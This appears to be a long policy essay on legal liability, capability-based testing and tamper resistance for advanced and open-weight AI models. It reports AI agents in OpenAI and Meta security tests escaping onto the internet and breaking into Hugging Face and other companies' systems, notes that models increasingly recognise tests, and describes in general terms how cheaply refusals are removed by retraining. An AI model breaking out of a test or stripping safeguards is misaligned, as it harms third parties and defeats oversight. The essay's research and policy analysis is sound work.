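American law already applies strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste, which stay dangerous even when everyone takes care. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argued in July that advanced AI belongs in this category. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, was writing after OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face and several other services. OpenAI didn't realise for nearly a week that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

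Porcaro's argument starts from developers' own descriptions of their models as increasingly good at breaking into computers, and their admission that guardrails will always be imperfect. If that is true, some risk remains however careful the developer is. Porcaro would make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it "jointly and severally liable", so a victim could collect the full amount from either. In the worked example, the victims could collect their $2 million from the host, which would then have to recover what it could from the user.

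Porcaro concedes that a court might not agree. Judges have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by the risk of physical harm, and many AI attacks only steal data or money. The Restatement, the leading American summary of the law, also excludes activities in common use, and more than a billion people use AI. Porcaro doesn't discuss this difficulty. A court might find that running thousands of hacking agents in a test is ultrahazardous but that asking a chatbot for a recipe isn't.

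The proposal also does less about open weights than it first seems to, because it covers hosts and users but not necessarily whoever trained the model. If a hacker runs Kimi K3 on rented machines, the victim might be able to sue the company that rents them out. But if the hacker runs a smaller model at home, the host and user are the same person, who may have no money to pay damages.

### The Senate push of September 2026

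On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents that hack other people's systems. Chris Painter, who runs the AI-testing nonprofit METR, testified that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI had launched in a security test took part in compromising Hugging Face. Liu reported that the subcommittee's chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, summed up his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it".

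The day before, Hawley had announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley was working with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, on what they called the AI Agent Accountability Act.

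Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. In the worked example, a developer that never considered the safeguard might be only negligent, while one that read its staff's warning and ignored it might also be reckless. Still, the bill would make developers and users responsible for separate choices, which fits shared responsibility better than blaming only one of them.

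Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing negligence, product liability and consumer protection laws could apply. But criminal laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to provide when an AI agent chose to hack. Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI cyberattack causes death or serious physical injury, which would limit it mostly to the physical harms that ultrahazardous activity law already covers. He also suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers under the main federal hacking law.

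Several senators worried that new rules would help China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the US did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place". But Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The worry about China applies more to rules that delay models than to compensation for victims, though large enough payments could delay models too.

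Other bills would cover more than hacking. In September 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI developers. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. This could include a company that strips the refusals from an open model and sells access to the result. The bill would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

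### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already replaced its 1985 product liability rules with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. Some will probably be late. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

The EU's product liability directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. It treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and AI providers as manufacturers. A victim still has to show that the product was defective, so a developer isn't liable for every harmful use. But if a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, the third party's role doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a court found an image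 generator defective, for example, its maker could not avoid liability by blaming the user who wrote the prompt.

The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The company in the worked example, which lost $2 million in an attack on its business computers, would probably get nothing under the directive.

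The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. The exemption is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation, according to the directive's introduction as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. It covers the developer who would bring the public $50 million and earn nothing. A company that builds the software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, so responsibility moves to a party that earns money from it.

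However, the exemption depends on how the developer supplies the software, not on how much good or harm the software does. A free model made for undressing people in photographs could qualify as easily as one made for translating medical leaflets. It is also unclear how many open-weight models qualify. The directive describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute. Llama may not fit that description because its licence imposes conditions. A release can also be free of charge and still be commercial. According to a chart from IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial.

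The directive also leaves gaps that a separate AI Liability Directive might have filled, but the EU withdrew that proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to revive AI liability rules. A Green member compared AI to a faulty phone charger, saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

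### The objection that liability deters too much

Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, argues that holding developers responsible for how other people use their models would end open release. Howell imagines a law that makes artists liable for any offence or harm caused by works that others base on theirs. Few artists would release anything, and those who did would control it tightly. Howell also imagines a car maker that has to pay when someone uses its car to carry a bomb. Howell argues that an AI developer under such a law could never let a model out of its control, and that this may be why some developers don't mind regulation.

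Product liability has driven companies out of markets before. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe manufacturers who paid extremely high premiums to insure against large damages awards, and write that many left the market entirely. Some of them may have sold products that did more harm than good, but others probably stopped selling useful ones.

Howell is right to object to strict liability for everything that users do with a free model, as the $50 million example shows. But the car example shows how a narrower rule can work. Car makers are liable for faulty brakes but not for car bombings, and they still sell cars. Howell concludes that developers alone can't be responsible for all consequences. Someone who thinks developers should share responsibility with users can agree and still hold developers liable for carelessly leaving out a cheap precaution.

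### Proving what the developer caused

Even a careless developer may escape liability because a victim can't prove that the carelessness made a difference. In the worked example, the safeguard would have prevented two attacks out of five. If nobody can tell which two, each victim can show only a 40 per cent chance that it would have protected them. Civil courts usually require a probability above 50 per cent, so all five would lose. The developer would owe nothing and would again have no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

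Courts could instead award compensation in proportion to the probability that the safeguard would have prevented the harm. Each victim would receive 40 per cent of $2 million, or $800,000, and the developer would pay $4 million in total, so it would gain by buying the $1 million safeguard. If nine in ten attackers could strip the safeguard, the probability would fall to 4 per cent and the total to $0.4 million, and the developer would rightly not buy it. *Causation and Foreseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) surveys the arguments for a fixed threshold and for proportional liability. The proportional rule gives developers better incentives here, but it requires courts to estimate how well a safeguard would have worked, and it compensates victims whom the safeguard wouldn't have helped.

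Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove what a missing safeguard would have done, but must still show that the model contributed to the harm. A developer can reply that the attacker would have caused the same harm without it. The user's own choice may also defeat the claim. The AI LEAD Act, as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), would make developers liable when a lack of reasonable care is "a proximate cause" of harm. Courts often use proximate cause to decide whether someone else's deliberate act broke the chain of causation, so developers could still use *Kennedy*'s principle as a defence.

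The EU directive makes proof somewhat easier. If technical complexity makes a victim's case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. But the victim has to know whom to sue, which was unclear even to the Tennessee teenagers' lawyers, who had a suspect and an app to investigate. If the user had run the model on their own computer, it would be even harder to work out whom to sue.

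## The case for duties that begin at dangerous capability

A lawsuit comes after the harm, and by then nobody can recall an open-weight model. Some people therefore want a check before release, but only on the few models that could do very serious damage. The law would not apply to a small model that a court runs on its own server. A developer would have duties only if tests found that its model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network.

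### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a version of this view in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout from the open letter defending open weights, and some people had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

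Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the US has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks open weights make no difference to this risk, since the most dangerous model might be one that only the Chinese army and security services ever see. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But he says that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

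He also wants the US to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He says every "sufficiently capable" model, open or closed, should have to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

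Only the testing duty begins at dangerous capability. Chip controls slow down harmless Chinese models along with dangerous ones, and a rule against distillation depends on how a company trained its model, whatever the model can do. Amodei doesn't assume that open models would fail the tests, and he mentions new training methods that might make them safer. But mainly because of biology, he doubts the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

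### Anthropic's interest and Masnick's criticism

Anthropic sells access to closed models and has not released an open-weight one. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* pointed out that Anthropic also has a more direct commercial grievance than any other company in the dispute, because the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denies this, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security, thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect.

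Mike Masnick attacked Amodei's statement in the technology blog Techdirt (2026). He reads Amodei as opposing a ban on open-weight models while wanting to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. He objects most to the measure against distillation. If tests can find dangerous capabilities, they will find them however the model got them, so Masnick thinks a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also rejects the claim that distillation is theft. He sees it as a way of learning from another model's answers, and he finds the complaint hypocritical from a company that built a library of pirated books and had to pay their authors a large settlement.

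He objects less to testing, which he calls obviously important and which would apply to Claude too. But he warns that a legal requirement can turn into expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford. In his view, the US has usually allowed new technologies and then worked out how to limit misuse, while vetting them in advance has tended to work badly and help foreign competitors. Open models could also become the basis of much other software, as Linux did for the internet, and if the US restricts them, he expects the world to build on Chinese ones. He worries less about Chinese influence when a model's weights are open, because users can adjust the model themselves. He says Amodei offers little evidence that AI differs from other software, where openness has helped people fix flaws faster. He also suspects Anthropic of "crying wolf" as marketing, since its warnings about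 its own products help justify limits on cheaper ones.

Masnick is right that if a test would catch a dangerous model, it doesn't matter whether the model was distilled. But distillation also affects timing. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the gap between the best closed and open models gives people time to prepare. If distillation keeps that gap short, stopping it would give people more time. It would also give Anthropic longer to sell its models without cheap competition, so Anthropic has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to support a rule against distillation.

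*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, takes a middle position on the cost of testing. It says that exempting smaller developers is the right structure, but that AI labs shouldn't set the thresholds alone. An exemption based on capability still wouldn't help a start-up that found a cheap way to build a frontier model, which is the kind of competitor Masnick wants to protect.

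### Where the duties would begin

Amodei doesn't define "sufficiently capable". Two longer proposals try to work out where the line should be. *Beyond the Binary*, completed in July 2025 by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, suggests tiers of release, with a model becoming more open as its developer shows that this is safe. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed procedure in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and at Z.AI, a Chinese company that makes the GLM open-weight models. Z.AI therefore also has a commercial interest in rules that still let it publish.

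| | *Beyond the Binary* | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Advanced models that exceed defined safety thresholds | Open-weight models near or at the frontier in dangerous fields |
| Who sets the line | Government AI safety institutes, with outside specialists | Mainly developers, starting from "red lines" in a companion framework |
| What allows full release | Credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks effectively | Acceptable risk even from versions without safeguards |
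| What could move the line | Better tracing and other safeguards | Stronger or weaker defences in society |
| What happens above it | Access for verified researchers, or perhaps no release | Staged or restricted access, or suspension |

Tse and colleagues would have duties begin at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones. The provider of a closed model can ban people who misuse it, which removes some of the risk. Open weights go to everyone at once, from ordinary users to organisations with as much money and skill as the developer. Ordinary users don't need to know how to remove a safeguard, because one professional team can do it and publish the result.

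Their threshold for dangerous capability also depends on how well society can withstand an attack. A model that finds flaws in hospital software is less dangerous if hospitals repair their systems quickly. Setting the threshold this way makes sense for a product sold in one country, but anyone in any country can download open weights. A developer would have to consider the worst-defended hospitals that someone could attack with its model, so the threshold might be very low.

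Another difficulty is that Tse and colleagues set the level of scrutiny for an open model by comparing it with the closed frontier. They recommend intensive testing and outside audits for a model that surpasses the frontier, standard tests for one that matches it, and lighter checks for one well behind. Because the frontier keeps rising, a model that needed intensive testing in January could get a light check in December, although it could do just as much damage. Their fixed red lines should catch some of these cases. Still, the existence of an equally capable closed model is a poor reason to test an open one less if the closed model's developer restricts that ability with monitoring and filters.

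Unlike California's SB 1047, neither proposal uses training cost to decide which models to cover. Training cost doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous a model is, but it is easy to check on an invoice, whereas measuring capability requires a test that people trust.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

An ordinary test sends a model requests and records its answers. If the model refuses to explain how to attack a power grid, the tester learns little about what it could explain if someone removed the refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore want testers to have access to the weights, so they can tamper with the model by training it on harmful examples or editing it directly, and then measure what it can do. Testers would compare the results with existing tools to find out how much the release adds, and would repeat the relevant tests after any important change, such as giving the model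 new tools.

A common objection to testing open models is that users will strip out the safeguards anyway. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too. That reply is weak, because the developer of a closed model may notice and close the user's account. A better answer is to test the open model as attackers will use it, with its safeguards removed.

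Such tests have problems. The testers have to guess how much money and effort an attacker would spend, and Tse and colleagues note that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The tests can also be dangerous. Mishcon de Reya describes how OpenAI's models escaped and broke into Hugging Face during a security test for which OpenAI had reduced their refusals. A law that required worst-case tests would also need to require secure places to run them.

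### Release, delay or withhold

After the tests, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. The developer may publish a green model in full, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one. They cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staging. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it through an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

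Staged release of this kind only delays public access to open weights. Once Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, anyone could download them. The delay could still be useful if the partners used it to find and fix the flaws that attackers would have looked for.

*Beyond the Binary* also describes ways to keep a model restricted permanently. Verified researchers could download it under security rules, as they do with sensitive medical records from the UK Biobank, or experiment with it in a closed environment without receiving the weights. The closed environment is safer, since a single leaked copy would turn a restricted release into an open one. The Brussels researchers accept that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier. Most of the world would then have no access to those models while the companies that built them still would, so Howard's worry about power would apply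 in full.

In the US, a government's power to withhold a model may also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

Tse and colleagues point out that several small risks can add up, even if each release looks acceptable by itself. They want developers to review periodically whether the threshold should move. But no developer sees the total risk, which depends on what all the others release. This is a reason to have a public body do the review, as *Beyond the Binary* proposes.

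### Developers abroad

Voluntary thresholds already produce odd results. In 2025 Anthropic said its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Yet anyone could download an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 for free, and it scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. As *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges, those benchmarks don't measure whether a model can help make weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But if it was more dangerous, Anthropic's caution would have achieved little.

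An American law would bind Anthropic but leave DeepSeek free to publish in China. However, the US could bar untested models from its market, as Just Security recommends. China already does something similar by requiring foreign and domestic developers to meet its internet regulator's content rules before offering a model to the public. The British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 shows that a Chinese model can be tested.

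Timing the worst-case test is harder. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. During those eleven days, outsiders could send the model requests but could not tamper with its weights. Unless a foreign developer cooperates, testers can't start the worst-case test until the weights are public and attackers can tamper with them too.

If a model then fails, the government has to stop people from using it, which amounts to a ban on that model. Amodei's objection to a general ban seems to apply here too. MacCarthy answers that a ban could stop companies attackers rely on from helping them, by preventing Hugging Face from distributing the weights and Amazon, Google and Microsoft from running the model. He points out that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though criminals still get them, and thinks a banned model would become much less attractive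 to ordinary users.

MacCarthy's argument works best for very large models. Hardly anyone can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at home, so an attacker would have to rent machines, and the biggest cloud companies are American. If the model fits on a laptop, the attacker needs only a copy. He accepts that hosts outside US jurisdiction are a gap in either case.

A ban would also be hard to write. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, Lawfare, 2026) asks what one would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The Atlantic Council raises awkward cases, such as a Chinese model that an American company runs on its own servers, or one that an American start-up has improved. A rule based on capability handles these better than one based on nationality, because a tester can examine the improved model directly. But there are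 thousands of modified models, and nobody could test them all.

Export controls have a similar weakness. If Khawam is right that they work only at the right points, a model's release is a poor point to apply them. Tech Policy Press explains that open weights have escaped US export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication, and Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, finds that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods. Chips are physical, scarce and traceable, and Mishcon de Reya regards computing power as the only thing a government can realistically control. This supports Amodei's proposal on chips but doesn't help his proposal on testing, since a shortage of chips can slow a foreign developer but can't make it run a test.

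The remaining difficulty is getting China to agree. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might accept limited rules on biological weapons because such weapons threaten it too. MacCarthy hoped to begin with the US–China talks planned for September, and argued that the US would have more to bargain with if it closed its own market to untested models. The staged release of GLM-5.3 suggests that at least one Chinese developer sees some value in caution. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on its own open-weight models, but neither development commits a Chinese company to safety testing.

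Testing would be useful even if China never agreed. When a test finds a dangerous ability in a closed American model, defenders learn what open models may be able to do some months later. They can use that time to prepare only if someone tells them the result.

### Washington's experiment in 2026

The US has begun to control some closed models by capability. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order requiring security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme for developers to ask whether an unreleased model was covered.

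Ten days later, before the scheme was ready, the government issued the export order that took Fable 5 offline. The order, a secret Commerce Department letter described in the Harvard Law Review, required Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. They stayed off for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, and came back after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

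Officials showed impressive control by getting a model withdrawn everywhere and obtaining stronger safeguards before it returned. Nobody could have done this with an open-weight model.

The order was a much worse way of managing dangerous capability. It came three days after Fable 5's release, when testing should already have been over, and it sorted users by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether they are dangerous. Anthropic protested that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. About 100 cybersecurity leaders said the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 the next day, citing the order as proof that American models were unreliable, and its shares rose 33 per cent. The Next Web found Anthropic's complaint ironic because the signatories of the open letter say much the same about restricting open weights. The two cases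 differ, though, because Anthropic could still switch off the model it wanted to keep selling.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing system that acts after the fact. It suggested that the administration was less afraid of the model than angry with Anthropic, which had tried to limit the military's use of Claude. A published threshold would have made it possible to check that suspicion.

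The next intervention looked more like staged access. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration completed a scheme in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the scheme as voluntary "in name only". Parts of a cyber test can reasonably be kept secret because the questions could teach attackers something, but that reason does not apply to the threshold or the results. An article in Just Security on Chinese models warns that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

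MacCarthy considers the apparent exclusion of open-weight models the scheme's main mistake. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. That decision alone would apparently exempt the new model from government review, even though nobody could switch it off after release, as a company can with a closed model.

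## Whether safeguards last once the weights are public

If Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, downloaded copies will have only the safeguards trained into them. If users can easily remove them, responsibility for misuse would fall either on the users or on Meta for releasing the model at all. But if some safeguards last, a developer could also be at fault for leaving them out.

### Why refusals come off so easily

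A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers teach it to refuse requests in a much shorter stage afterwards, which changes how it responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A library would get a similar result by deleting a book from its catalogue but leaving it on the shelf, where people who don't rely on the catalogue could still find it.

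*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that describes this late training as a "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. Further training can remove the wrapper quickly because the model only has to stop refusing and doesn't have to learn anything new about the dangerous subject.

Retraining a model on harmless data can also weaken its safeguards, as Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench*. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents may therefore make it less restricted without meaning to. The researchers also tested deliberate tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model, at least one kind of tampering made harmful answers far more likely while preserving at least 90 per cent of the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

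### How common removal has become

Removing a model's refusals used to take time and expertise. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR in May 2026 that the job once required a senior data scientist, but that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop could now do it. NPR also reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one recent method, up from about 600 in 2024.

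That figure counts uploads, not users, and many of the uploads may be versions of the same few models. It also leaves out models that people altered in other ways or never uploaded. But the number of copies matters less than it seems to, because everyone who can find one good copy can use it.

The same has happened with image generators. Modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to the International AI Safety Report.

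Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep Heretic, his program for removing refusals, available if sites like Hugging Face took down the models people make with it.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Some simulate attacks during training and adjust the model so that the attacks fail. Others try to damage the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, a method called "unlearning".

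Neither approach has worked well so far. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Inventors of a defence often report that it withstands thousands of examples or more, but Casper and colleagues found that independent testers have undone even the best defences within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. One likely reason is that inventors tend to train a model against a narrow set of attacks, while a real attacker can try others. Defences that last longer also tend to make the model less fluent and less knowledgeable in general.

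Five of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested had extra defences of this kind, and the defences failed in all five. A developer who relies on such a defence today can't honestly promise that it will stop a determined user.

### Leaving dangerous material out

A more promising approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used ordinary training text for one model, and for the others they removed most of the biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

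The filter first flagged every document that contained suspicious terms. In some versions, a small AI model then sorted the flagged documents into those to keep and those to leave out. The strictest version skipped that step and dropped every flagged document, about one in twelve of all documents, including many harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training the model.

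O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions, but about as well on other subjects. The researchers then tried to train the filtered models on the missing biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Retraining on harmless text quickly undid one of those later defences, but it didn't give a filtered model the missing knowledge.

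One weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding another defence after pretraining helped, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model probably adds little in such cases, since a person who can find the text can also read it.

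Filtering also seems to work for specialist knowledge but not for general behaviour. Researchers found that removing toxic text from training data did not reliably make models harder to misuse. A model needs rare facts to explain how to alter a virus but not to insult someone. Filtering may therefore do a lot to prevent misuse for biological weapons but very little to prevent harassment.

Cybersecurity knowledge is harder still to filter out, because much of what helps someone attack a computer also helps someone protect it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. Developers also have a commercial reason not to try very hard, since many customers want a model that is good at programming.

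### What it costs to undo a filter

Ten thousand training steps are inexpensive to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable training data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but think the data may not be. The research data and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make and covered only a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge. Someone with the expertise to assemble data on real weapons probably needs the model's help least. Filtering therefore protects better against amateurs than the $100 computing cost suggests. But if one expert group retrains the model and publishes the result, filtering no longer protects against anyone.

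Later studies have given mixed results. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and can help scientists design new proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected their performance on other tasks. Both the effect and the cost of reversing it grew with the size of the model, but even the largest model cost only about $80 to reverse.

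*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes that filtering caused the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* at all. In tests of the same models, the filtered model's advantage could disappear without any change in what either model knew. The tests lasted only a few hundred steps, so they don't show what would happen in a longer attack.

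*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual pieces of text from training data works better than removing whole documents, and that the benefit grows with model size. It still recommends against relying on filtering alone.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and also trained the model at regular intervals to get worse at predicting some of them. For their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took 20 times as much retraining as it did after filtering alone. For their smallest, it took only three times as much, so the method may work better on even larger models. But even for the largest model they tested, the retraining took only about 2 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of what the model had learned from in pretraining.

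That is far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different models and defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well one answered questions. Until researchers agree on a standard test, a developer's claim that its model resists a certain amount of retraining won't mean much by itself.

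### Parts that a developer can delete

Filtering produces one model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, even for a vaccine laboratory that needs that knowledge. A developer could train a second model for the laboratory, but training an advanced model twice is extremely expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round this. The researchers work mostly at the company AE Studio and collaborated with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns from it less often or not at all. The knowledge therefore collects mostly in the module, which the developer can later switch off or delete.

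For an open release, the developer would delete the module before publishing the weights, so users would have nothing to switch back on. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted laboratories. It would then have abilities that the public doesn't have. Howard and Weidmann worry about this kind of concentration of power, though here it would be limited to a few subjects.

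Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. One training run gave them 16 versions of the model, since each of the four modules could be on or off. Deleting a module removed its knowledge about as well as filtering did, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Five separate filtered models would have required five times as much training.

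GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training documents had no subject label. After filtering, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85 per cent of the way through its training. With GRAM, it did as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through, which still leaves considerable knowledge of those subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which studied an earlier version of the idea, also found that labelling errors affected it less than filtering. This matters because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

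The simulated tampering was also fairly mild. The attacker had about half a million tokens of text, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data or computing power to recover some of the knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text, not how much the models could help with a real task.

Amodei called this research promising in the July statement that Anthropic published. Anthropic is more cautious in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so mixed up with general knowledge that no method can separate them. So it would be unreasonable to blame a developer today for releasing a model without GRAM.

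### What open developers report doing

Developers already use filtering. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in no more than three sentences. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss described tests in which the developer tampered with the model before release. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders can't check undisclosed work.

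Filtering doesn't always succeed, either. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss, but they couldn't easily compare that result with the successes because developers rarely say how much they filtered or how. They also list more basic open questions, such as whether a model can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text, and whether larger models need stricter filters because they learn more from each example. Above all, nobody knows whether any resistance to tampering can be strong enough to stop much misuse when retraining a model may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

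### Licences and use policies

Developers can also forbid harmful uses in writing. A licence lets people use, change and share a model, sometimes with conditions, and an acceptable-use policy lists what they may not do with it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how often licences and acceptable-use policies appear on the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

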